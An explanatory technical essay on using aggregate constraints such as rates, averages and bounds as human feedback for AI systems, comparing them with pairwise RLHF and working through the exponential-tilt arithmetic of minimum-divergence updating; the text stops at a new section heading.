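# Aggregate constraints as human feedback: teaching AI systems with rates, averages and bounds instead of pairwise comparisons

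## Comparisons and constraints: two formats of feedback

Aggregate constraints are a form of human feedback for AI systems in which a person makes a statement about many outputs together instead of judging them one at a time. Two examples are "at most 2% of answers may be harmful" and "half of the generated biographies should be of women". Checking either statement requires looking at more than one output.

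Most human feedback comes from comparisons instead of aggregate constraints. A developer shows someone two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. The reply is a pairwise label. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these labels to train models, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the technique with the success of ChatGPT. Lambert's book now treats RLHF as one stage in a longer series of training steps, but RLHF is still the main technique for teaching style, tone and other preferences that are hard to write down. A pairwise label is one kind of point label, which means any judgement about a single item or a single pair. Following a pairwise label from the person's choice to the trained model helps show what an aggregate constraint adds.

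### From a choice to a reward

A survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The person prefers GPT-4's answer. The label contains only the prompt, the two answers and the winner. Developers like this format because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

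To turn such choices into numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring option has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if the gap is 3. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can only reveal differences between scores.

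People can compare only a tiny fraction of the answers a system might produce, so developers train a reward model, a neural network that predicts the score of any answer. As Lambert describes the usual method, developers start with a language model and add a small final layer that produces a single number. They then adjust the network to increase the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the person's choice in each labelled pair.

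The meaning of the scores depends on the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that pairwise data encode only the probability, for each pair, that one answer beats the other. Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predictions lie closest to those probabilities, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. Sometimes no set of scores fits exactly. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, and all three pairs are equally common. The best fit then gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if people had no preferences.

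### The training objective

A language model defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, which means that every possible answer has a probability and the probabilities add up to one. If an answer has probability 0.6 and the developer samples a thousand times, it will appear about 600 times. The expected value of a quantity is its long-run average over such samples. If answer A has probability 0.6 and a reward of 0.4, and the only other answer, B, has a reward of zero, the expected reward is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

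KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It averages the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, weighting each answer by its new probability. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If two answers start at 50/50, a shift to 60/40 gives a divergence of 0.02 nats, and a shift to 98/2 gives about 0.6.

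With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the language model to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(trained model from base model)

where the base model is the model as it stood before the feedback. The developer picks β, a positive number that works as a price on each nat of movement. The penalty has a practical purpose. A reward model is accurate only for text like the text it learned from, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that the penalty keeps the trained model in that region and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Their own method does without a separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly, but it has the same optimum, so the arithmetic below applies to it as well.

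That optimum has a simple form. Multiply each answer's base probability by exp(r/β) and rescale so that the total is one, an operation known as an exponential tilt. For two answers this comes to

odds of A over B after training = base odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

### Why comparisons do not fix a rate

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the base model produces the two answers equally often. The odds that a person prefers A are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the fitted reward gap is ln 1.5 = 0.405. With β = 1, training multiplies the model's odds of giving A by 1.5, so it gives A 60% of the time. With the same labels but β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the model gives A 98% of the time. The next table adds more values of β and a base model that gives A only 20% of the time.

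| β | Share of A after training, from an even base model | Share of A after training, from a 20% base model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 23% |
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% |

So the output share depends on β, a training setting that labellers didn't choose, and on the base model, which they hadn't yet corrected. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that, in general, the trained model reproduces people's preferences only if β is 1 and the base model gives both answers equal probability. At β = 0.1, any preference stronger than 70% turns into an output share above 99%, which they call preference collapse. This happens even when the reward model's scores represent human preferences perfectly.

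A base model is also unlikely to favor two responses equally. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the base model's relative preference between the responses in a pair was very often close to 0 or 1. They suspect that length is the cause, since the probability of a text is a product with one factor per token, and a longer text usually has a much lower probability.

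A developer could tune β to get the right share on one question, but no single β works for both base models in the table, because the 50% base model needs β = 1 to reach 60% and the 20% base model needs β of about 0.23. A developer who tunes towards 60% also already has a target rate in mind, and so is implicitly using an aggregate constraint.

The biographies are a harder case. Suppose a base model writes 80% of its biographies about men. Labellers compare a good biography of a woman with an equally good one of a man and split evenly, so the reward gap is zero. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that training then leaves the ratio between the two answers exactly where the base model had it, and that lowering β does not change it. Even if every labeller wanted an even mix, pairwise comparisons would give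 them no way to ask for one.

Scoring outputs one by one can also disturb a mix that was already fine. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) prepared a model to solve mathematics problems in five languages in nearly equal proportions, then trained it further with a reward for correct answers only. The model came to concentrate on Chinese for GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and on Spanish for the competition problems of the MATH benchmark. The reward came from an answer checker rather than people's comparisons, but in both cases the feedback scores individual outputs and gives no target for the mix.

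A serious objection to this is that comparisons do contain a rate if you read them the right way. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, then exp(r), suitably rescaled, is a probability distribution over answers, called the annotator's implicit preference distribution. One could use that distribution as the finished model. With only A and B to choose from, it would give A 60% of the time, whatever the value of β.

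Xiao and colleagues used much the same idea in a method that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. The pure form of the method ruined OPT-1.3B's text, raising perplexity (lower usually means more natural text) above 2,300, compared with about 7 for standard training. A version that also used the base model to guard against improbable text worked better. On Llama-2-7B, it cut the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, still far from a match.

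The reply wrongly assumes that a 60% preference should always become a 60% output share. That may be right for tea versus coffee, but Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a common misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it in half of its answers. A split over drinks and a split over a factual error can produce the same labels, so someone has to specify which frequency is wanted, and the comparison format provides no way to do that.

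### The parts of an aggregate constraint

An alternative is to state the frequency directly. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, did this for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They set target averages for chosen quantities and sought a model that meets them while staying as close as possible to GPT-2 in KL divergence. In their running example, every text must be about sports and 50% of texts must mention a female character. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, later showed that standard RLHF is a special case of training a model towards a target distribution, and that this broader approach can express goals that RLHF cannot.

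An aggregate constraint has four parts: a feature, a population, a target or bound, and a tolerance. A feature is a function that gives each outcome a number, such as 1 if the answer is a refusal and 0 if not. The population is the set of prompts, outputs or people that the average covers. The average is the feature's expected value, or moment, and for a yes-or-no feature it is a rate.

| Constraint | Feature | Population | Target or bound | Tolerance |
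|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of biographies are of women | 1 if the subject is a woman, else 0 | Biographies for prompts that name no person | Equal to 50% | 3 points either way |
| Few harmful answers | 1 if a reviewer would judge the answer harmful, else 0 | All answers given in a month | At most 2% | None |
| Few refusals in a subgroup | 1 if the answer is a refusal, else 0 | Answers to medical questions asked in Spanish | At most 5% | 1 point |

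Each part can go wrong on its own. If the population of biographies included requests for a biography of Napoleon, a model could meet the target only by ignoring some users' requests. The tolerance matters because people measure rates on samples. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% will often show anything from 47% to 53% in a sample of a thousand. Fitting the model is also approximate. Khalifa and colleagues stopped once the squared distance between the estimated averages and the targets fell below 0.01, which allows an error of nearly ten percentage points for a single rate.

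Features can be numerical as well as yes-or-no. For example, "Answers should average at most 200 words" is an aggregate constraint with length as its feature. When the feature is a cost and the system acts over many steps, bounding the expected cost is a constrained reinforcement learning problem. Khalifa and colleagues call a target of exactly 100% on a yes-or-no feature a pointwise constraint, because the average can reach 100% only if every output complies.

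Subgroup rates need care when the model's output determines who is in the subgroup. Suppose at least 40% of the biographies of scientists should be of women, and the model decides how many scientists to write about. The rate is then a ratio of two averages, and the model can change both. The constraint can still be written as a bound on a single average. Each biography of a woman scientist scores +0.6, each biography of a man who is a scientist scores −0.4, and everything else scores 0. The average score is at least zero exactly when women make up at least 40% of the scientists.

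The constraints so far have been about a model's outputs, but people can also state them about labels that nobody has seen. A moderator may know from an audit that 12% of a batch of 5,000 comments are abusive without knowing which ones, and a developer can train a classifier whose predictions over the batch average 12%. A constraint can also be about a belief. Suppose a delivery robot gives equal probability to three reward functions, in which a minute of a customer's time is worth 10 cents, 50 cents and $1.50. The average is 70 cents. If a person says that the average should be 50 cents, the robot must shift probability towards the lower values, although the person has ruled out none of the three. The same arithmetic works for probabilities over moral views.

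One weakness of a rate is that it doesn't specify which cases should count towards it. Over a million answers, a 2% bound permits 20,000 harmful ones, whether they are all rude jokes or all instructions for making poison. Similarly, a model could meet the 50% target while writing lively biographies of men and dull ones of women. Someone who compared the biographies in pairs would notice the dullness at once and could record it with a pairwise label.

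## How people choose and state a constraint

Someone who wants at most 2% of a chatbot's answers to be harmful has to decide who judges harm, which answers the limit covers, why the number is 2% and not 1%, and whether 2% is a ceiling or a target. Researchers at Google worked through similar choices for classifiers, programs that label each input positive or negative. Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, observed that many practical goals can be expressed in terms of how often a classifier gives a positive result on a chosen set of examples. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, added more goals to the list and renamed the constraints "rate constraints".

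### Goals as rates on chosen datasets

Let p⁺(D) be the share of examples in a dataset D that a classifier marks positive. A rate constraint bounds one such share or a weighted sum of several. Goh and colleagues give the example of a company that can afford to send a printed catalogue to only 10% of its customers, so it needs p⁺(all customers) to be 10%. Engineers call this rate the classifier's coverage.

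A different dataset gives a different goal. Recall is the share of truly positive cases that a classifier finds, so it is the positive rate on those cases alone. Cotter and colleagues imagine a classifier that awards free school lunches and must find at least 95% of the neediest pupils. If D[y = 1] holds those pupils, the constraint is

p⁺(D[y = 1]) ≥ 0.95

Churn is the share of decisions that change when a new classifier replaces an old one, h. A company that will accept changes to at most 5% of decisions can write

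(c⁺(D[h = −1]) + c⁻(D[h = 1])) / |D| ≤ 0.05

where c⁺ and c⁻ count the examples that the new classifier marks positive and negative. The first term counts old rejections that become acceptances, and the second counts old acceptances that become rejections. Goh and colleagues wanted this limit because testing is expensive. Suppose the old classifier is 70% accurate and the new one 75%. If they disagree on only 5% of cases, about a dozen freshly labelled examples are enough to show that the new one is better. If they disagree on 55%, the engineers need closer to 1,000.

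Fairness goals compare rates between groups. Statistical parity requires the same positive rate in every group, so a bank must approve the same share of men and women for loans. Equal opportunity requires the same recall in every group. If half the deserving children on the east side of town get free lunches, half the deserving children on the west side must too. The two goals can conflict. If 40% of east-side children and 20% of west-side children deserve a lunch, a perfect classifier satisfies equal opportunity but violates statistical parity. Choosing the dataset for a rate, such as all children or only the deserving ones, is therefore a policy decision.

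### Measurement, population and slack

Some rates are easier to measure than others. Engineers can compute coverage and churn on millions of unlabelled examples because these rates depend only on the classifiers' decisions, but recall and equal opportunity require someone to decide what the right answers were. Cotter and colleagues warn that fairness goals that depend on labels are less convincing when people don't trust those labels.

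A limit on harmful answers has the same problem, because a reviewer or an automatic detector has to measure the rate. Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 2% of a model's answers are harmful, the detector will flag about 2.8% of them all. If it flags 2%, about 1.1% are harmful. The person who chose the limit should know whether it applies to the true rate or the flagged rate.

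A constraint on a small set of carefully labelled examples can correct for unreliable labels in a large training set. In one problem at Google, a classifier decided which business listings to show for a search such as "coffee near me". The engineers had about 70,000 training examples with unreliable labels and 1,814 that experts had labelled carefully. Training on the unreliable labels alone gave an error rate of 36% on the expert set, above the 33% the engineers wanted. Training on the expert set alone raised the error rate on the larger test set from 35% to 39%. Cotter and colleagues then trained on the large set with a constraint of at least 67% accuracy (at most 33% error) on the expert set. Several of the constrained models met the constraint and did as well on the large test set as the unconstrained model.

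Constraints on small populations are less reliable, though, because a model can meet a constraint on its training examples and miss it on new ones. Cotter and colleagues saw this with Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They required recall in each of four groups to be at least 95% of overall recall. The constraint for Black people was based on only 345 positive training examples. One method cut the worst violation in training from 8.0 percentage points to 1.8, but on new data the violation was 5.6 points, the same as with no constraint. They advise practitioners to expect this and set the bound tighter than the rate they need.

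The choice between an equality and a bound also affects training. Cotter and colleagues recommend writing an equality as a lower and an upper bound with some room between them, which makes training more stable. If that room is set as a ratio, training can loosen the constraint by producing more false positives in every group. For example, if no group's false positive rate may exceed 125% of the overall rate, an overall rate of 4% allows a group 5%, and an overall rate of 8% allows it 10%. A fixed allowance of one percentage point above the overall rate gives much less incentive to raise the overall rate.

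Requiring equal accuracy across groups carries a further risk when one group is harder to classify than another, since the easiest way to comply may be to do worse on the easy group. Setting a minimum accuracy for every group avoids this. Cotter and colleagues required similar positive rates across five age groups in an experiment on bank marketing. One resulting model satisfied the constraint by predicting the more common outcome for everyone. Its error rate was 11.4%, compared with 9.4% without the constraint, so its accuracy alone would hardly have revealed that it was useless.

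### The absolute meaning of a constraint

Engineers with several goals could instead add a penalty for each one to the training objective and choose its weight. Cotter and colleagues argue against this because the weights can interact in unexpected ways, especially when the goals concern different datasets. They argue that a constraint has an absolute meaning, so a requirement of 80% recall in India means the same thing alone or alongside a hundred requirements for other places. Anyone can also check afterwards whether the model meets it. Cotter and colleagues claim, based on their experience at Google, that practitioners find constraints easier. Their experiments compare training algorithms, and none compares engineers who set bounds with engineers who set weights.

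The argument is right about what a constraint means, but other constraints still affect whether it can be met and how hard it is to meet. Suppose 120 of a company's 1,000 customers would buy again, and the company can send 100 catalogues. Even a perfect classifier can reach only 100 of the 120 buyers, a recall of 83%. A manager's demand for 95% recall is therefore impossible to meet, although either the recall target or the catalogue limit would be easy to meet alone. If the manager settles for 80%, the classifier must find 96 buyers with 100 catalogues, so it can make only four mistakes. With 300 catalogues, it could make 204 mistakes, so the same 80% target would be much easier to meet.

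An example from Google shows how much accuracy a constraint can take away. Engineers wanted to replace a classifier that discarded irrelevant search results, and the replacement was to lose at most 5% of the old classifier's correct decisions in each of ten regions. Without that limit, the new classifier cut the error rate from 39.7% to 27.6% but overshot the limit by 32 percentage points in the worst region. With the limit, one method reached an error rate of 32.4% and overshot by 1.3 points. The engineers gave up almost five points of accuracy to preserve more of the old classifier's correct decisions, and the 5% figure alone isn't enough to judge whether that was worthwhile.

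Conflicts between constraints can also be useful, because an infeasible set forces somebody to choose between incompatible goals. Weighted penalties always produce some model, so training may sacrifice one of the goals without anyone noticing. Goh and colleagues still urge extreme care with constraints that require a model to classify a set of especially embarrassing examples correctly, because they can leave no acceptable model.

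Bounds are therefore most natural when the number comes from outside the model, such as from a catalogue budget, a law or the performance of the current system. One example is the 80% rule in US law, under which certain decisions must favour one group at least 80% as often as another. A doctor weighing missed cancers against false alarms usually has no such number and needs to see which error rates are achievable before choosing one.

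### Comparing error rates in pairs

Metric elicitation lets the doctor choose without naming a number. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) proposed showing a person two confusion matrices and asking which is better. A confusion matrix gives the shares of all cases that are true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The person makes a pairwise choice, as in RLHF, but each option describes results over a whole population. The method shows only matrices that some classifier can achieve, so the person can't choose an unachievable result.

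The simplest version assumes that the person scores a classifier by

a × true negatives + (1 − a) × true positives

with a between 0 and 1. If a is 0.125, a missed cancer is as bad as seven false alarms, because 0.875 is seven times 0.125. Now take a patient whose estimated probability of cancer is q. Flagging the patient adds (1 − a)q to the expected score through true positives and gives up a(1 − q) through true negatives. The gain is at least as large as the loss when q ≥ a. The best classifier for this doctor therefore flags everyone with a probability of at least 12.5%, and finding the doctor's favourite threshold is the same as finding a.

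As the threshold rises from 0 to 1, the doctor's score climbs to a single peak and then falls. This allows a binary search, which halves the range of possible thresholds in each round:

1. The program starts with thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and asks the doctor to compare the confusion matrices of neighbouring thresholds. The doctor prefers 0.25 to 0.5, so the peak lies below 0.5.
2. It divides the range from 0 to 0.5 in the same way. The doctor prefers 0.125 to both 0 and 0.25, so the peak lies between those two.
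3. It divides that range again. The doctor prefers 0.125 to both 0.0625 and 0.1875, which become the new limits.

Two more rounds narrow the range to about 0.03, with 0.125 in the middle. Each round needs at most three or four comparisons. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, and that no method can improve on that rate. Their guarantee allows for wrong answers, but only when the person considers the two matrices almost equally good. It doesn't cover someone who misreads a chart or clicks carelessly.

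Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, ran the first test with real people. Ten participants aged 25 to 28, all with at least some graduate education, compared hypothetical cancer-screening systems. The researchers derived these systems from a model trained on half of a set of 699 breast cancer records, and used charts to show each system's results for 100 patients. After the search had found a participant's weights, the participant compared fifteen more random pairs of matrices, and the researchers counted how often the weights predicted the answers.

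The weights matched between 73% and 100% of each participant's answers, with an average of 91%. The match was 87% or higher for nine participants and 100% for three. Participants' trade-offs differed widely. One treated a missed cancer as less than twice as bad as a false alarm, while two treated it as about 31 times as bad.

These match rates are less impressive than they look. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline for comparison, and simple geometry suggests that even a crude one would have done well. Hiranandani (2021), in a fuller account of the same study, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, explains that the program drew the check questions at random from around a central point, so the pairs differ in every direction equally often. On such pairs, the rule "always choose the system with fewer missed cancers" would agree with the seven-to-one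 doctor about 95% of the time, and someone who cared equally about both errors would agree about 80% of the time. Fifteen of these questions can show that a participant worries more about missed cancers, but they can hardly distinguish a ratio of 7 from a ratio of 31.

The interviews are better evidence for the method. Every participant knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing two matrices was easier than putting a number on the costs, though their answers do not show that the resulting weights were right. Participants also took longer when two matrices were close, and some said those choices were difficult, which fits the assumption that mistakes happen mainly on close pairs.

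Later work has extended the method more than it has tested it on people. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi et al., 2025) adds considerations such as money and response time to the trade-off, but its experiments used synthetic data.

The search produces weights, so a person who wants a constraint must derive it from the result. The doctor can look at the preferred confusion matrix, see that it misses, for example, 2 cancers per 100 patients, and adopt that rate as a limit. The limit matches the weights for this classifier, but if a better one becomes available, the best option under the seven-to-one weights might miss only 1 cancer per 100 patients, while the old limit would still allow 2. Someone who sets a limit this way should revisit it when the technology changes.

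### How well people judge proportions

Many constraints require people to state a number, and people are poor at estimating proportions. In spring 2025, YouGov asked 3,906 Americans to estimate the sizes of five groups, including transgender people, gun owners and pet owners. Respondents greatly overestimated the small groups. People tend to underestimate large ones. In an earlier YouGov survey, the average estimate of the share of adults with at least a high school degree was 65%, when the true share was 89%. Estimates were most accurate for shares near 50%, such as the married share, which respondents put at 55% when it was 51%.

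Expertise may not help much. *The misperception of Asian subgroup representation in STEM* found that people with advanced degrees in science and technology also misjudged the shares of Asian groups in those fields.

Part of the pattern is statistical. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* explains that even unbiased error pushes average estimates towards the middle of the scale, because a percentage can't go below 0 or above 100. Suppose the true rate of abusive comments is 2%. If four moderators in five know this and the fifth guesses at random between 0 and 100%, the average answer will be about 12%. A classifier trained to match that average would flag about six times as many comments as it should.

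Psychologists disagree about how much of the error arises when people turn an impression into a number. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, attribute the error to uncertainty, which leads people to shift their answers towards the group sizes they would expect in general. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, agree that this happens but argue that the impression is also wrong, because rare things attract attention and stay in memory. In their experiments with colleagues, 45% of the faces shown were Black, and participants' average estimate was above 50%. A shift towards expected sizes of between 0% and 50% can't explain this result, because it can't push an estimate of 45% past 50%.

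If the error arises only when people produce a number, a statistician could correct their answers afterwards. But if it affects what people notice, a reviewer supervising a model might read a few hundred biographies and believe that women already make up half of them when the share is lower. Kardosh and Sklar's evidence concerns faces, and the effect may differ for text, but the reviewer can avoid the risk by counting.

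People also misjudge how many others agree with them. According to *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, they tend to believe that about two thirds of others share their answer to a question, almost regardless of how many do. Someone who sets a target such as "70% of users should find the answer acceptable" may therefore misjudge how far the model is from it, and a poll would be a better guide.

A person who sets a limit of "at most 2% harmful" is saying what they want, so the number isn't mistaken in the way that an estimate such as "12% of these comments are abusive" can be. But what people want depends on what they believe the facts are. Kardosh and Sklar describe an experiment in which people who learned the true size of a minority were more supportive of policies to promote diversity than people who relied on their own impressions. Similarly, a person who believes that 10% of answers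 are harmful may regard a limit of 5% as strict, but would choose a different limit on learning that the current rate is 3%.

Clear presentation can help people choose a constraint, within limits. Hiranandani's charts drew on earlier research in which people unfamiliar with machine learning struggled with the terms and layout of ordinary confusion matrices and preferred a flow chart. The charts showed results as counts out of 100 patients, which made some different systems look identical, so Hiranandani recommends counts out of 10,000 or more for fine comparisons. Similarly, harmful-answer rates of 0.2% and 0.4% both round to zero in 100, but they are 20 and 40 in 10,000. Participants also asked for the share of cancer patients that each system missed, in addition to the share of all patients, which is a rate on a different population.

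### Acceptable error rates for AI

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked people to set an acceptable error or refusal rate for an AI system and then checked whether the result satisfied them. The nearest work asks people to react to errors. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) surveyed Finns about automated screening that wrongly flags innocent passengers. They were generally tolerant, though their answers varied with travel context and gender. The survey left out criminals the system misses and assumed that a human check always clears the innocent. Respondents therefore judged false alarms at their least harmful, without weighing them against missed criminals, and a limit based on their answers might be too loose.

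*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) asked participants to rate a system that looks for people in images. Participants gave perfect detection about 95 points out of 100. When the system missed people who were barely visible, the rating fell to around 70, and missing someone obvious lowered it further. Participants rated frequent misses worse than rare ones and minded less when a miss was very brief. A single miss rate would treat all these cases alike, so to capture these judgements a developer would need a separate limit for each kind of miss, or a feature that gives the worse kinds a higher number.

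## Minimum-divergence updating: the smallest change that meets a constraint

Suppose a model refuses 20% of borderline requests and its developer wants it to refuse 10%. Many models would meet that target. One might handle the remaining requests just as the base model did, while another might give them all the same reply. The standard way to choose among these models is to take the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model, so that the model changes no more than the constraint requires.

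### The exponential tilt

Let a(x) be the base model's probability of outcome x, φ(x) the feature and μ the target. The rule picks the distribution p that minimises

KL(p from a) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / a(x))

among all distributions that give φ an average of μ. The answer is an exponential tilt:

p(x) = a(x) exp(λφ(x)) / Z

Here Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and the multiplier λ makes the average equal μ.

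A short argument shows why no other distribution does better. Take any distribution c that also meets the constraint. The formula for p implies that ln(p(x)/a(x)) = λφ(x) − ln Z. The average of the right-hand side is λμ − ln Z under both p and c, because both give φ the average μ. Under p, the average of the left-hand side is the divergence of p from a. Under c, it is the divergence of c from a minus the divergence of c from p. So

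KL(c from a) = KL(c from p) + KL(p from a)

The divergence of c from p is positive unless the two are identical, so every other compliant distribution lies further from the base model than p. *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (Csiszar, 1975) compares this identity to Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergence in place of squared distance.

In the refusal example, the base odds of a refusal are 20 to 80, or 1/4, and the target odds are 10 to 90, or 1/9. The tilt must multiply the odds by 4/9, so λ = ln(4/9) = −0.81. The divergence is

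0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.037 nats

Suppose the base model's other outputs are short answers (50%) and long answers (30%). After the tilt they make up 56.25% and 33.75%, so the ratio is still five to three. A developer could also reach the target by giving all ten freed percentage points to short answers, but the divergence from the base model would then be 0.040 nats. By the identity, the extra 0.003 nats is the divergence of that alternative from the tilted model.

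The ratios among refusals don't change either. A curt refusal and one that offers a helpline number both lose half their probability. A developer who wants to get rid of only the curt ones needs a different feature.

| Target refusal rate | Multiplier | Divergence from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | −0.35 | 0.008 |
| 10% | −0.81 | 0.037 |
| 5% | −1.56 | 0.094 |
| 1% | −3.21 | 0.181 |
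| 0% | minus infinity | 0.223 |

The multiplier is also the rate at which divergence from the base model grows as the constraint tightens. It is about 0.81 at a target of 10%, so lowering the target to 9% should add about 0.81 × 0.01 = 0.008 nats, and the exact increase is 0.009. If the constraint is an upper bound and the base model already meets it, the multiplier is zero and the model doesn't change.

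In the last row of the table, the tilt removes refusals and scales up all other outputs in proportion. The result is the base model's distribution conditioned on the output not being a refusal. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) uses this kind of conditional distribution to define the smallest change that stops a model from producing unwanted text. The paper measures the divergence of the new model from the old one because the reverse divergence is infinite whenever the new model rules out something the old one could produce.

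Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, show that a developer can sample from the conditioned distribution without any training, by drawing outputs from the base model until one complies. The divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the share of base outputs that comply, here −ln 0.8 = 0.223 nats. If only one output in a thousand complies, the divergence is 6.9 nats and each usable answer takes a thousand attempts on average.

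### Several constraints at once

With several constraints, the exponent has one term per constraint, each with its own multiplier. To estimate the multipliers, Khalifa and colleagues draw a batch of texts from the base model, weight each text by exp(λφ), and adjust the multipliers until the weighted averages are close to the targets. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 200 refusals, giving each refusal a weight of 4/9 makes the refusals count as 89 out of 889, which is the desired 10%. This works only if the batch contains examples of the feature. If the base model mentions a topic once in 100,000 texts, a batch of 1,000 will probably contain no mention of it, and no weight can raise the average.

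When constraints apply to overlapping groups, meeting one can break another. Suppose the base model produces 20% refusals, all of them short, along with 40% short answers and 40% long ones. The developer wants 10% refusals and wants half of all outputs to be short. Imposing the refusal target first gives 10% refusals, 45% short answers and 45% long ones, so 55% of outputs are short. Imposing the length target next lowers that to 50% but also lowers refusals to 9.1%. Repeating the two steps shrinks the errors each time, and the mix converges to 10% refusals, 40% short answers and 50% long ones. Csiszar proved that such cycles converge to the minimum-divergence solution when the number of possible outcomes is finite and a solution exists. His procedure generalises one that statisticians already used to adjust tables to known row and column totals.

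Outright bans are simpler. Zhang and colleagues point out that bans can be applied in any order, because an output with zero probability stays at zero through every later update. For the same reason, no constraint can make a tilted model produce an output its base model couldn't.

### Origins and axioms

The rule grew out of a principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes published in 1957. He proposed that someone who knows only certain averages should adopt the distribution with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one that fits those averages. For example, if someone knows only that a die's rolls average 4.5, the principle makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the face with one spot fewer. Khalifa and colleagues note that Jaynes's principle is the minimum-divergence rule for a base distribution that gives every outcome equal probability.

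In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to show that consistency requires this rule. They laid down four axioms for any method of updating a distribution on a constraint:

- The method should give a single answer.
- The answer should not depend on the units or coordinates in which someone describes the outcomes.
- If two systems are independent and the new information concerns each separately, treating them separately or together should give the same result.
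- If outcomes fall into separate groups, information about one group should not change the relative probabilities inside another.

Minimizing the squared distance between probabilities violates the last axiom. Suppose the model that refuses 20% of requests also gives short answers 50% of the time, long answers 29.9% of the time and gibberish 0.1% of the time. To cut refusals to 10%, the least-squares solution adds 3.3 percentage points to each of the other three outcomes. This raises gibberish from 0.1% to 3.4%, whereas the exponential tilt raises it only to 0.11%.

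Researchers still dispute whether the axioms single out KL divergence. Grove and Halpern's *Probability Update* (2013, first presented in 1997) calls such criteria plausible but not compelling. Korbel and Jizba's *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2019) shows that the Shore–Johnson axioms allow a considerably wider class of entropies than previously thought. Caticha and Giffin's *Updating Probabilities* starts instead from a method due to John Skilling and argues that only the logarithmic form remains.

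For a single yes-or-no feature, as in the refusal example, any rule that preserves relative odds within each of the two groups gives the same answer. The choice of divergence matters when features are numerical or groups overlap.

### The reward that a constraint implies

In RLHF with a KL penalty, the optimal model multiplies each base probability by exp(r/β), while minimum-divergence updating multiplies it by exp(λφ). These factors are equal when r = βλφ, so an aggregate constraint is equivalent to a reward on the feature. The 10% refusal target is equivalent to a reward of −0.81 for each refusal when β = 1, or −0.081 when β = 0.1.

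The difference is in how the developer finds the weight. Someone who guessed a reward of −1 at β = 1 would get a refusal rate of 8.4%. Someone who reused the correct −0.81 on a new base model with a 40% refusal rate would get 23%. A developer who specified the 10% target would solve for the weight again and get −1.79 for the new model.

The implied reward corrects one particular base model and doesn't measure quality. In the earlier example, the base model wrote 80% of its biographies about men, so a 50% constraint implies a bonus of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for each biography of a woman. If the model had written 80% of its biographies about women, the same constraint would have implied a penalty of the same size. Applying the bonus to a model that already writes an even mix would make 80% of its biographies about women. Anyone who wants to reuse the feedback on another model should therefore keep the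 constraint and discard the reward. A later section covers how to train a neural network to match the tilted distribution.

### Beliefs about values

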